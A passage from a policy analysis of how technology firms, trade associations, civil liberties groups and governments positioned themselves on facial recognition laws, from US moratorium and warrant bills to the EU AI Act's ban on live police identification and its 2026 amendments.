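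Her colleague Matt Cagle made a sharper demand in the reply to Microsoft, ACLU (2020), asking the company to halt its "current efforts to advance legislation" that would legitimize police use in several states. California's AB 2261, with Microsoft as its only listed supporter, had died eight days earlier. Cagle argued that a company could not refuse to sell to police because the technology was dangerous and also lobby for laws that let police use it. Microsoft could answer that the laws would make the technology less dangerous. It went on supporting safeguards bills in Maryland for the next three years.

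Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked the most useful questions. In a letter to Jeff Bezos on June 16, Office of Rep. Gomez (2020), he pointed out what Amazon's announcement had left unclear:

- whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police departments, as well as stop them from using it
- whether it would stop developing the system
- whether the pause covered federal agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE)
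- whether it covered existing contracts
- whether Amazon would submit the software to NIST before police could use it again
- what would happen after a year if Congress had not passed a law.

Gomez also resubmitted 11 requests that he said Amazon had ignored or answered badly, the oldest from July 2018. One was for the results of any internal tests for accuracy and bias. Another asked whether Amazon audited how police used the software. He also wanted to know why it sold police a product that they could run at the default 80% threshold when it recommended a higher one. (He gave the recommended figure as 95%, while Amazon's published guidelines had 99% for police.)

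Several of these requests overlap with what Amazon had asked Congress to require of others. For example, its guidelines encouraged police to publish reports on their use of facial recognition, and Gomez had been trying since February 2019 to get a list of the agencies Amazon supplied. A company can reasonably keep customers' names confidential, but Amazon could have answered the questions about its own pause in a few sentences.

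### A federal moratorium

On June 25, two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley, all Democrats, introduced a national moratorium bill. All three companies had just asked Congress to address facial recognition.

The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020* (2020) would have barred federal agencies from obtaining or using facial recognition, or any information derived from it, until Congress passed a law specifically authorizing a use. Vanian (2020) reported in *New bill would bar federal agencies from using facial-recognition technology* that the bill also covered recognition by voice or gait. The sponsors cited the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, which had just become public.

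The bill had strong enforcement provisions. It would have barred the federal government from using illegally obtained information as evidence, and it would have let people harmed by a violation sue, or state officials sue on their behalf, according to LegiScan's *US HB7356* (2020).

The bill would have withheld certain federal law enforcement grants from state and local governments that did not follow substantially similar restrictions, but it would not have canceled their laws or directly forbidden them to use the technology. Washington's new law, which allowed police use under conditions, would not have qualified. A police department there would have had to choose between its facial recognition system and the grants, as would Detroit's, which had arrested Williams.

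The sponsors reintroduced the bill the next year. The U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2021* (2021) defined the systems it covered as software that recognizes people "in real time or on a recording or photograph." That definition includes software a detective uses to search a mugshot database.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft do not seem to have publicly supported or opposed the moratorium bill when it was introduced. Trade groups were more active. Quartz's *The lobbyists set to fight a US ban on police facial recognition* reported that they had been quietly lobbying to soften federal rules and avoid an outright ban, and that the US Chamber of Commerce had organized a letter in 2019 urging leaders to keep the technology legal. The letter predates the bill, so it is evidence of the Chamber's view of bans in general.

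The table compares the three bills. A dash means no known statement on the bill.

| | Blunt and Schatz, March 2019 | Coons and Lee, November 2019 | Markey, Merkley, Jayapal and Pressley, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Companies | Federal agencies | Federal agencies; state and local ones to keep certain grants |
| Main rule | Consent, except for security uses | Warrant for tracking a person longer than 72 hours | No use until Congress authorizes it |
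| Searching mugshots for an unknown face | Not covered | Allowed without a warrant | Barred |
| Enforcement | FTC and state officials | Court remedies | Lawsuits by individuals and states; excluded evidence |
| State laws | Stricter ones survive | Not affected | Not canceled, but weak ones cost grants |
| Microsoft | Praised the sponsors | Support | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – |
| IBM | – | – | – |
| Result | No action | Died in committee | Died in committee; reintroduced in 2021 |

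Congress had other options between these, such as the U.S. Senate's *Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act* (2020). The bill would have had a commission recommend rules for government and commercial use, including whether officials should ever use the technology without a warrant. This was close to the national dialogue that Krishna asked for a few months later, but he did not mention the bill in his letter.

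### Which law would have ended Microsoft's pause?

Microsoft's pause was supposed to last until a national law governed the technology. Neither of the bills it had praised would have meaningfully met that condition. The consent bill excluded the police. The warrant bill covered federal agencies, which Smith had declined to include in the pause, but not the city police departments to which Microsoft had stopped selling.

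Smith told the same interviewer that Washington State's law could serve as a model for the federal government. That law lets police search a mugshot database without a warrant, so a federal version would presumably have ended the pause while still letting police make the most common use of the technology without a judge's approval. Smith reasonably wanted to avoid a choice between permitting the technology and banning it, but the promise was less demanding than the phrase "grounded in human rights" suggested.

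### What became of the pauses

Amazon extended its pause on May 18, 2021, about three weeks before its one-year term ended. *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021), a Reuters story, reported that the pause would last "until further notice." This answered, at least for the time being, Gomez's question about what would happen if Congress failed to act. The extension was a stronger commitment than the original because it had no expiry date, but Amazon could end it whenever it liked, with or without a law. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said in ACLU (2021) that the threats from police use were "identical" to those of the year before.

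The extension counts in Amazon's favor because Congress had missed the informal deadline, the protests were over, and Amazon could have resumed sales by letting the pause expire. There is less evidence of its support for federal legislation. In September 2019 Bezos said that his policy team was working on regulations, which IBTimes UK's *Amazon facial recognition legislation proposed to US Congress* described as a draft law that the company hoped Congress would adopt. Amazon's position on the three main bills is still unknown.

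IBM was the only one of the three companies to endorse, without qualification, a federal bill that touched on facial recognition. In March 2021 its vice president for government affairs, Christopher Padilla, wrote to members of Congress urging them to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act (Padilla, 2021). The 2020 version of that act would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to a news report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. The ACLU thought the body camera provision was too weak and asked for changes.

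Padilla gave four reasons for supporting the act: holding police accountable for misconduct, letting people seek damages, widening the power to investigate, and reporting on deadly force. Facial recognition was not among them. IBM supported the act, but citing the letter as evidence that the company supported federal limits on facial recognition would be an overstatement. The act did not become law.

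Lobbying reports show little about what the firms did in private. IBM and Microsoft report a single total for their federal lobbying and list facial recognition as one subject among many, according to Biometric Update's *Critics of facial recognition out-lobbying well-known vendors*. Their spending on it could have been large or close to zero. Spending on facial recognition can be separated out for some smaller firms. The parent company of Clear, which verifies travelers' identities, spent $1 million of its $1.5 million lobbying budget on the subject, and the biometrics firm Ideal Innovations spent $114,000. Associations of police chiefs and sheriffs also listed facial recognition in their reports. Even the separate amounts do not show which bills the firms supported or opposed.

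### Faces in broader surveillance bills

By 2026 some members of Congress were including face data in broader bills on government surveillance. Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches* (2026) describes a bill from that spring covering biometric identifiers, location data, communications records, financial transactions and other personal data. The bill would require warrants for biometric searches, which the Coons and Lee bill had not covered unless tracking followed.

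Lee was still working on warrants in March 2026, when he and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The bill would add warrant requirements and other privacy limits. It would also renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act until April 2030. That foreign surveillance power was due to expire on April 30, 2026.

Broad bills like these make a company's position harder to interpret. A cloud company might support such a bill to reassure customers about their emails, or oppose it because of the cost of handling warrants, without having a view on face searches. A company's position should be listed under facial recognition only if a letter or testimony discusses the biometric provisions.

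## Company positions on the European Union's limits on live facial recognition

Congress passed none of its facial recognition bills, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. The drafting took three years and produced several official texts, giving companies many chances to request changes. The detailed requests about this clause came mainly from trade associations, and governments pushed harder than either the companies or the associations.

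An EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

### The temporary ban of January 2020

A draft European Commission policy paper that leaked in January 2020 raised the option of banning facial recognition in public places for up to five years, with exceptions for research and security. Days later in Brussels, the heads of Google and Microsoft took different positions on such a ban.

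Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, backed the EU's push for a temporary ban on facial recognition. The Japan Times (2020) reported that he wanted governments to act "sooner rather than later" and thought that "maybe there's a waiting period." Brad Smith of Microsoft objected that a ban makes no sense if a reasonable alternative would address the problem "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver," according to SC Media's *Alphabet CEO supports EU push to temporarily ban facial recognition*.

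Smith gave two reasons for opposing the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet, Microsoft Disagree On EU’s Proposed Facial Recognition Ban*. He said that charities were using the technology to find missing children, and that the only way to improve a technology "is to use it." The first is a good argument against a ban without exceptions. The second is weaker because the draft exempted research, and developers can measure and improve their systems on stored photos, as they do in NIST's tests.

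Pichai's support for a pause went further than anything Microsoft, Amazon or IBM had said by then, and the ACLU welcomed it. But he qualified his support, and a pause would have had little effect on Google, which had already promised to hold off selling the technology. Neither man was talking about a bill, so these statements belong with the companies' general calls for regulation.

The Commission dropped the ban from the paper it published in February. It treated remote identification as high-risk instead, according to Biometric Update's *New EU AI strategy puts remote biometric identification in high risk category*. Microsoft's summary of its reply to that paper listed five main suggestions, including leaving "space for positive uses of AI," and none of them mentioned facial recognition.

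### Live and after-the-fact identification

The AI Act uses the term "remote biometric identification," which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The term covers recognition by voice or gait as well as by face, but not verification.

Identification is live when the system captures a face, compares it and names the person without significant delay, as when a camera at a station entrance checks each passer-by against a list of wanted people. Identification is after the fact when police search with footage recorded earlier, such as a still from a shop camera. The live category covers more than ongoing surveillance, because a single scan counts even if nobody follows the person afterwards.

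The Act bans live facial recognition but permits delayed use, so it matters how long the delay must be. Washington State's law sets no minimum. The Commission's guidelines are somewhat clearer: under them, a delay counts as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded her. That could still be only minutes in a busy station.

In their joint opinion of June 2021, Europe's data protection authorities doubted that the distinction between live and later identification should matter so much, arguing that later identification can be just as intrusive. Someone deciding whether to join a protest may not care whether the police will identify her that afternoon or the following week.

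### Four versions of the rule

The Commission's April 2021 proposal banned police from using live identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for victims of crime, such as missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in crimes on the European Arrest Warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve the use first, except in an emergency. The proposal classed after-the-fact identification as high-risk, which allowed its use subject to rules on testing, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

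Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023), in *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, pointed out that the proposed ban did not apply to companies and asked why the Commission trusted them more than the police. Part of the answer is that EU data protection law already restricts what businesses may do with biometric data.

The Council kept this structure in December 2022 but loosened it by also letting police look for suspects in any crime that their country punished with at least five years in prison. It was stricter in one respect, applying the rules to anyone acting on behalf of the police.

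In June 2023, the Parliament instead removed all three exceptions and deleted the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, so the ban would have covered shops too. For recorded footage, its version would have required a judge's permission in advance and a link to a serious crime that had already happened.

The final Act restored the exceptions with a shorter list of crimes.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
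|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Suspects police may look for live | Arrest warrant list, if punishable by 3 years or more | Same list, plus any crime punishable by 5 years or more | None | 16 listed crimes, if punishable by 4 years or more |
| Live identification by shops | High-risk | High-risk | Banned | High-risk, where other law allows it |
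| Detective's search with a shop camera still | High-risk, no judge | High-risk, no judge | Judge's prior approval, serious crimes only | High-risk, no judge if the suspect is unknown |
| Export of banned systems | Not covered | Not covered | Banned | Not covered |

Only the Parliament's text would have required a judge's approval before police searched a facial recognition database. The other three texts lack this requirement, as do Microsoft's 2018 proposals and Washington's law.

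### What police must do before using each kind

Under the final Article 5, the exceptions do not by themselves permit anything. A country has to pass a law allowing live identification, and it can allow less than the Act does or nothing at all. After that, a police force has to take these steps:

1. Assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, registration can wait. The part of the database for police systems is closed to the public.
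2. Get approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency the force can start first, but it must apply within 24 hours, and if the answer is no, it must stop and delete the data and results.
3. Use the system only to confirm the identity of the person it is looking for, with limits on time and place.
4. Tell the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, about each use.

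A force may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

Article 26 sets a lighter rule for recorded footage. Police who want to find a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a court or administrative authority for approval within 48 hours of starting. They do not need approval to make an initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts linked to the crime. They must document each use in the police file, and untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person are unlawful.

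As written, the Act's requirement for meaningful human review is stricter than any of the American ones. Two trained people must separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border agencies, for which it would matter most.

### What the civil liberties side asked for

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, helped organize Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to end biometric mass surveillance. In 2021 the campaign opened an official EU petition, which fell far short of the million signatures needed to oblige the Commission to respond.

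The campaign group EDRi (2021) asked EU legislators to prohibit remote identification "in publicly accessible spaces for any purpose." The ban would have covered police and shops, and both live and recorded footage, with no exceptions. In May 2022 EDRi and 52 other organizations repeated the demand in a letter to members of the Parliament, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy advocates urge EU to prohibit ‘biometric mass surveillance’ with AI Act*.

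In a joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, took nearly the same position as the campaigners. They wanted a ban on any automated recognition of human features in public places. Xabier Lareo, who presented the Supervisor's case to a biometrics conference, added that the office did not oppose "any or all types of biometrics" (Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*). The regulators' support gave the campaigners' demand more weight than the American calls for a moratorium had, because they enforce privacy law.

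The Center for Democracy & Technology's European office asked more narrowly for the ban to cover "generalised scanning," meaning systems that check everyone who passes, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. In practice, this would have ruled out most live identification, since a camera has to scan everyone to find one wanted person.

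The Parliament's text gave campaigners most of what they wanted on live identification but much less on recorded footage. They then tried to keep those gains. A week before the final talks, the European Network Against Racism published *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), a statement calling on the Council to support a full ban.

### What the vendors' associations asked for

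Eurosmart represents the digital security industry, and its members include the French biometrics company Idemia. Its requests are the most precise of any on the vendors' side. In Eurosmart's *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the association asked the Parliament to keep the Commission's Article 5(1)(d) "as is" and to reject four numbered amendments that would have removed the exceptions. A year later, after the Parliament had voted for the wider ban, Eurosmart (2023) replied clause by clause:

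- Article 5, on live identification: go back to the Commission's proposal.
- Article 5, on recorded footage: delete the new limits.
- Article 2, on exports: delete the ban.

On paper this is "oppose" for the Parliament's version and "support" for the Commission's.

Some of the arguments were good. Eurosmart said that an export ban would leave the world market to suppliers from countries with weaker rules, and that the EU already had controls on exporting surveillance technology. It was right that the Parliament's phrase for serious crimes referred to a list of broad areas, such as organized crime, that each country would have defined differently. It also warned, as did Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, that waiting for a judge would slow investigations. An emergency exception would have prevented much of that delay, but Eurosmart asked legislators to drop the limits altogether.

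The 2022 paper offered poor evidence for the benefits of live identification, the use it defended. It credited biometric identification with 138,000 matches in French criminal cases, but its footnote points to France's DNA database. Its other figure, 1,500 people identified with Interpol's facial recognition system, comes from searches with stored images rather than live identification.

Eurosmart also argued that phones and search engines can track people too, yet nobody proposes to ban them. But people can leave a phone at home, unlike a face. Eurosmart said that courts and the rule of law made abuse in the EU very unlikely.

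The association proposed its own safeguards. Police would have had to justify the number of faces in their database, and the system would have enforced that number as a hard limit, which would also have reduced false matches. The weakness is that police would have set the limit themselves. The system would also have logged every addition to and removal from the database for at least 12 months, and the Commission would have ruled on whether each deployment was lawful. Several of these duties would have fallen on vendors.

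The two sides also disagreed about definitions. An airport gate that compares a traveler with everyone enrolled in a fast-track program performs identification, but Eurosmart wanted the law to call this "verification." Its reason, which it had stressed in 2022, was that these travelers register in advance and consent, but the definition it offered in 2023 doesn't mention consent.

A second association, the Secure Identity Alliance, was concerned about a different clause, the Commission's proposal that high-risk systems be assessed before they reached the market. Its *Artificial Intelligence (IA) Technologies* described this assessment as a threat to intellectual property unless trusted third parties handled it. Axon had a similar concern in Washington, that outside testing would expose trade secrets.

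### What single companies said about the ban

Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) supported the "vision and direction" of the Commission's proposed AI Act and asked for changes, mainly to move duties from suppliers to the organizations that use their systems. In the one sentence on live facial recognition, Microsoft saw room to strengthen people's rights "in relation to law enforcement use of remote biometric identification technology." This suggests support for tighter rules, but Microsoft didn't specify a clause or a change, so it could have meant a shorter list of crimes or a longer impact assessment. The post links to Microsoft's full response, which would be better evidence.

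Microsoft no longer raised the subject by the final negotiations. Its 12-page paper *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, dated September 11, 2023, lists the issues the company considered crucial and proposes redrafted clauses. Most of it concerns the large models behind products like ChatGPT. It doesn't mention biometric identification or request any change to the ban the Parliament had voted for three months earlier, even though Smith had called a temporary ban a meat cleaver. Microsoft's grade is therefore "silent."

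One request in the paper would have affected facial recognition indirectly. Microsoft wanted systems in the high-risk categories, which include remote identification, to count as high-risk only if they posed a significant risk. Suppliers would have made that judgment themselves and kept it on file without notifying a regulator. A vendor of software for searching recorded footage could then have tried to avoid the rules by judging that its product posed no significant risk. The final Act lets suppliers make such a judgment in limited cases but requires them to register it.

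Idemia's position is harder to determine. Its website has an interview with one of its technology chiefs about what the Act means for police, but the company published it after the Parliament had passed the law, too late to show what it wanted. Papers from Eurosmart, Idemia's industry association, show what the association's members could agree on. Idemia also had a less visible way to influence the rules, through the technical standards that will determine what many of the high-risk rules mean in practice. Biometric Update's *Biometrics community breaks down details of AI Act proposals in EAB workshop* reported that an Idemia expert, Pierre Gacon, presented the work on an international standard for remote identification systems at an industry workshop. Vendors' experts are normally involved because they know the technology best, but few campaigners attend such meetings.

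Google's position on Article 5 is unknown beyond Pichai's remarks, and IBM's is also unknown. The companies' replies to the Commission's consultations are the place to look for both. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, found that Google and Microsoft had concentrated on general-purpose AI. Microsoft, Google, IBM and Idemia are not known to have publicly endorsed or opposed the Parliament's ban under their own names.

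### Governments asked for more than the vendors did

The governments' requests are better documented, because reporters obtained the minutes. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analyzed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In November 2022 France's representative said the exclusion of security and defense from the Act "must be maintained at all costs." Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries later supported this position. In November 2023 France and six other governments pushed for a longer list of crimes, and Greece wanted an explicit exclusion for prisons and border areas.

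At their meeting in June 2021, some interior ministers wanted a separate law for police use of AI, but too few countries agreed. Police forces later claimed credit for many of the Act's exemptions, according to Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*.

The table sets the requests beside the result.

| Request | Who made it | In the final Act? |
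|---|---|---|
| Ban remote identification in public for everyone | EDRi, data protection authorities | No |
| Keep police exceptions to the live ban | Eurosmart, the Council | Yes |
| Drop the export ban | Eurosmart | Yes |
| No new limits on recorded footage | Eurosmart | Partly |
| Exclude national security | France and eight other governments | Yes |
| A longer list of crimes | France and other governments | Mostly no |
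| Enforced limit on database size | Eurosmart | No |

Eurosmart got much of what it asked for, but this is weak evidence that it had much influence. The exceptions were in the Commission's text before Eurosmart wrote either paper, and the Council, which has a vote on the law, had already endorsed them. The Parliament gave up its full ban as part of a trade. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* relays a report that the Parliament's negotiators were considering limited live use in return for concessions elsewhere. The omission of an export ban is the most likely case of vendor influence, though the Council's text had never included one.

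The two interests partly overlapped. In November 2023 French officials warned the other governments that companies might move away if the EU did not permit wider use of the technologies. The national security exclusion applies whatever kind of body does the work, so it can cover a private supplier. Maggiore and colleagues quote Anton Ekker, a digital rights lawyer, who expects the exemptions to matter little in practice because national constitutions still protect people.

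### The ban in force, and the delay for everything else

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The guidelines explain in detail how to assess the effect on fundamental rights, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, but they don't bind the courts. The penalties took effect in August 2025. Each country decides whether to allow fines against its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks the rule may face no fine.

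Eurosmart had been confident that abuse was unlikely. Soon afterward, Hungary made taking part in Pride events an offense and used facial recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 crimes, so identifying marchers live would be unlawful. If police use recorded images, whether this counts as live identification depends on how long a "significant delay" is.

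Italy is an example of how the exceptions become national law. Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, reported that the EU warned at the end of July 2026 that the government's draft decree on police facial recognition would breach the Act. The governing parties also quarreled over the draft. The government approved a changed version in August. According to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, the basic scheme is unchanged but has more safeguards: a prosecutor and a judge both check each request, and police may not keep a permanent biometric archive. Italy had switched on live facial recognition by October 1, according to McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*.

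The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but that summer the EU amended the Act and moved the date for uses such as remote identification to December 2, 2027. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the ban on live identification and added bans on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the changes. Until December 2027, the 48-hour approval rule for recorded footage and the two-person check do not apply, and a detective's search of that footage depends on national law and the EU's existing data protection rules for police.

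The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* summarizes an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which attribute the amendments largely to lobbying by big technology companies. Both explanations could be right, since late standards gave companies a good argument for a delay that many of them wanted anyway. The campaigners' claim concerns Google, Meta and the industry in general, so it does not show that a facial recognition vendor asked for more time.

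## Why firms backed different rules

A recorded position shows what a company did with a bill but not why. Microsoft's support for safeguards bills, for example, fits four explanations:

- Conviction: the company believes that regulated use is better than either a ban or no rules. It should then ask for the same rules whether or not a ban is likely, and accept some that cost it money.
- Rivals' costs: the company wants rules that burden competitors more than itself. It should support duties it already meets and resist the others.
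- Heading off a ban: the company would rather have no law, but it offers a mild one when a ban looks possible. Its interest should fade once the danger passes.
- Backing what can pass: the company expects some law and supports whichever text has the votes, hoping to influence the details. Its position should follow the majority, even toward stricter rules.

Political scientists have had the same trouble interpreting business support for Medicare, the US health insurance program for people over 65. Business groups and their allies endorsed versions of it as it became likely to pass, and some scholars read late endorsements like these as signs that business drives new welfare programs. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, argued that these groups never wanted Medicare. In 1960 they backed a small program for the poor, hoping to reduce demand for Medicare. After the 1964 election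 made Medicare nearly certain, they and their allies promoted limited alternatives.

Broockman addresses this problem by comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences. He had access to recordings of President Johnson's phone calls and the papers of the Chamber of Commerce. Most of the vendors' internal papers are still private, so the best available test is to compare vendors with different interests.

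### What the vendors had at stake

There seems to be no public figure for how much of any vendor's facial recognition business came from police, but the vendors can be roughly ranked. In June 2020, Microsoft had no US police departments as customers, and Amazon had some. Motorola Solutions and Axon both sell equipment to police. The Security Industry Association's *SIA New Member Profile* (2020) describes Rank One Computing, a small developer, as having a mix of customers that included government agencies and large financial institutions.

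It is easier to find out who entered NIST's voluntary tests. Microsoft had entered them by 2018. So had Rank One, which pointed out in 2020 that several prominent vendors had not, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. By February 2021, *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) listed Vigilant Solutions, a police supplier that Motorola had bought, among the developers.

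Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST's tests. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, explained why in early 2019 in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that the service ran on a large system inside Amazon's cloud and that nobody could download it for testing elsewhere. He offered to work with NIST on tests through the online interface. This only partly explains why Amazon did not take part, because Microsoft also sold a cloud service and had still submitted algorithms.

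| Vendor | Police customers | Could outsiders test it online? | In NIST's tests? | Position on outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No US departments in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Wanted the law to require it |
| Amazon | Some | Yes | Not in early 2019 | Sought changes to the clause |
| Small developers | Varied | Usually not | Rank One, yes | Trade association wanted NIST's tests to count instead |
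| Motorola Solutions | Yes | Unknown | Vigilant, by early 2021 | None recorded |
| Axon | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Wanted private data and trade secrets protected |

### Who wanted which test

The dispute over testing looks like good evidence that firms backed rules that would raise their rivals' costs, because Microsoft and the small developers each wanted the kind of test that suited them. Compliance also has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out about AI rules generally.

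Amazon's position is harder to explain. It asked for changes to Microsoft's clause, even though that clause should have suited it better than a NIST requirement. Amazon already sold Rekognition through an interface.

Wood's post suggests why. He complained that outside researchers had tested the wrong feature, one that guesses traits such as gender, and had used an outdated version without disclosing their confidence threshold. Amazon had already opened its product to outsiders, so the remaining drawback was publicity from tests it did not control. After a similar finding about Microsoft's product and darker-skinned faces, particularly women's, chief executive Satya Nadella ordered his researchers and engineers to fix it, Insurance Journal reported. Microsoft would have had less to fear from published results if it expected to score well.

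This keeps the rivals' costs explanation viable but weakens it, because almost any position on testing will fit if "cost" can include any embarrassment a company might foresee.

The coverage of Washington's 2019 privacy bill is evidence against the explanation that the company wanted to burden small competitors. The bill applied only to companies that processed data on at least 100,000 consumers or earned half their revenue from selling personal data. Many small developers would presumably have been exempt from the testing clause, while Amazon, the larger rival, would have been covered. The 2020 law had no such threshold and applied to any vendor selling facial recognition to a Washington agency.

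Brad Smith's main argument for a law was that it would prevent a "race to the bottom," in the words of *Microsoft Wants Rules for Facial Recognition*, a Wired report reposted by Dissent (2019). That argument is consistent with both conviction and a wish to raise rivals' costs. Smith could have been sincere and still have wanted the law because it would bind Microsoft's competitors too.

### Suppliers to the police

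Motorola opposed Washington's 2019 moratorium bill even after a committee had removed the moratorium. The simplest explanation is that the remaining rules restricted its customers. Avoiding a ban could not have been its only motive, and it was not simply backing whatever bill could pass.

That motive is not among the four listed, but it explains the trade association's behavior better than any of them. Erickson and Tappan, the heads of the Security Industry Association and the International Biometrics + Identity Association, wrote to a Senate committee asking it to delay a bill limiting face scans at airports. They cited more than $150 million of public investment and systems in use around the clock. Much of that money had presumably gone to companies like their members.

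The association's positions also look more consistent when each bill is compared with existing law. Allowing use under certain conditions is a loss to vendors where there is no law, but a gain where there is a ban. In Washington and Maryland in 2020, few rules limited police use, so a safeguards bill added restrictions, and the association opposed it. Colorado already restricted schools' use of the technology when legislators approved a bill in 2025 that allowed it in some situations, such as alerting staff when someone under a court order enters the grounds. The Security Industry Association's *Colorado Legislature Approves Facial Recognition Technology for School Security Despite Other Restrictions* (2025) commended the sponsors.

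Maryland's 2024 law is an exception, since it added limits and the association supported it. The bill had police support and passed unanimously, so a reasonable explanation is that the association backed it because it could pass.

### Microsoft and the threat of a ban

The main evidence that Microsoft wanted to head off bans is where and how it lobbied. It supported bills requiring safeguards in states that were also considering moratoriums, and the draft it was probably circulating would have canceled local rules. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown told Quartz that getting ahead of calls for bans lets companies "steer the conversation better." IBM said openly that it feared bans, so the motive existed in the industry.

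But Smith first called for a law in July 2018, before any American city had banned the technology. Microsoft also kept supporting safeguards in Maryland after the 2020 moratorium bill there failed, and in 2022 it asked for a testing requirement to be added. If the company had wanted only to stop a ban, it would not have needed to do this, though the testing requirement would have been a small burden.

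The idea that firms back whatever bill can pass explains Microsoft's behavior poorly. In both 2019 and 2020, the company stopped supporting a Washington bill after a House committee made it stricter. Its praise for the law that finally passed fits this explanation, but it would also fit the other three.

### What research on corporate lobbying adds

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, studied 505 replies to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Respondents rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, including human oversight, accuracy and record keeping, from 1 to 5. After statistical adjustment, businesses averaged 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and nongovernmental organizations 4.72. So businesses favored binding rules, but milder ones than everyone else did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries, as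 one would expect if commercial interests were shaping the answers. However, businesses could give high scores without committing to anything, and they were rating general requirements rather than the text of a bill they might object to.

Declared positions on bills may reveal more about what firms want than donations or other friendly gestures do. Thieme's *Moderation or Strategy?* used records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbyists can or must declare their clients' positions, and combined them with legislators' votes to place companies and politicians on one ideological scale. Most corporations and trade groups were more conservative than their political donations implied.

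Modest steps by companies may weaken the demand for strict laws. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*) found that all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter regulation when companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programs. The effect was strongest when a whole industry joined. In a mathematical model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), companies facing an active regulator restrain themselves to forestall public rules, which benefits the companies and hurts the activists.

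This research suggests that the sales pauses of June 2020 relieved some pressure, but probably not much, because other suppliers kept selling. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies in which announced changes to corporate practices could instead increase public support for a law, depending on people's politics. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on facial recognition.

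A law that matches a company's wishes may have passed because the company persuaded legislators, because they already agreed with it, or because a compromise happened to produce the same result, so the match alone does not prove that the company influenced the law. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the rules that govern them, a process now called regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly and companies know more than regulators.

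*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. It examined the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The paper found little sign that public comments alone produce capture. But it covers only what companies submit openly, so it would miss meetings like the closed talks over Washington's privacy bill in 2019.

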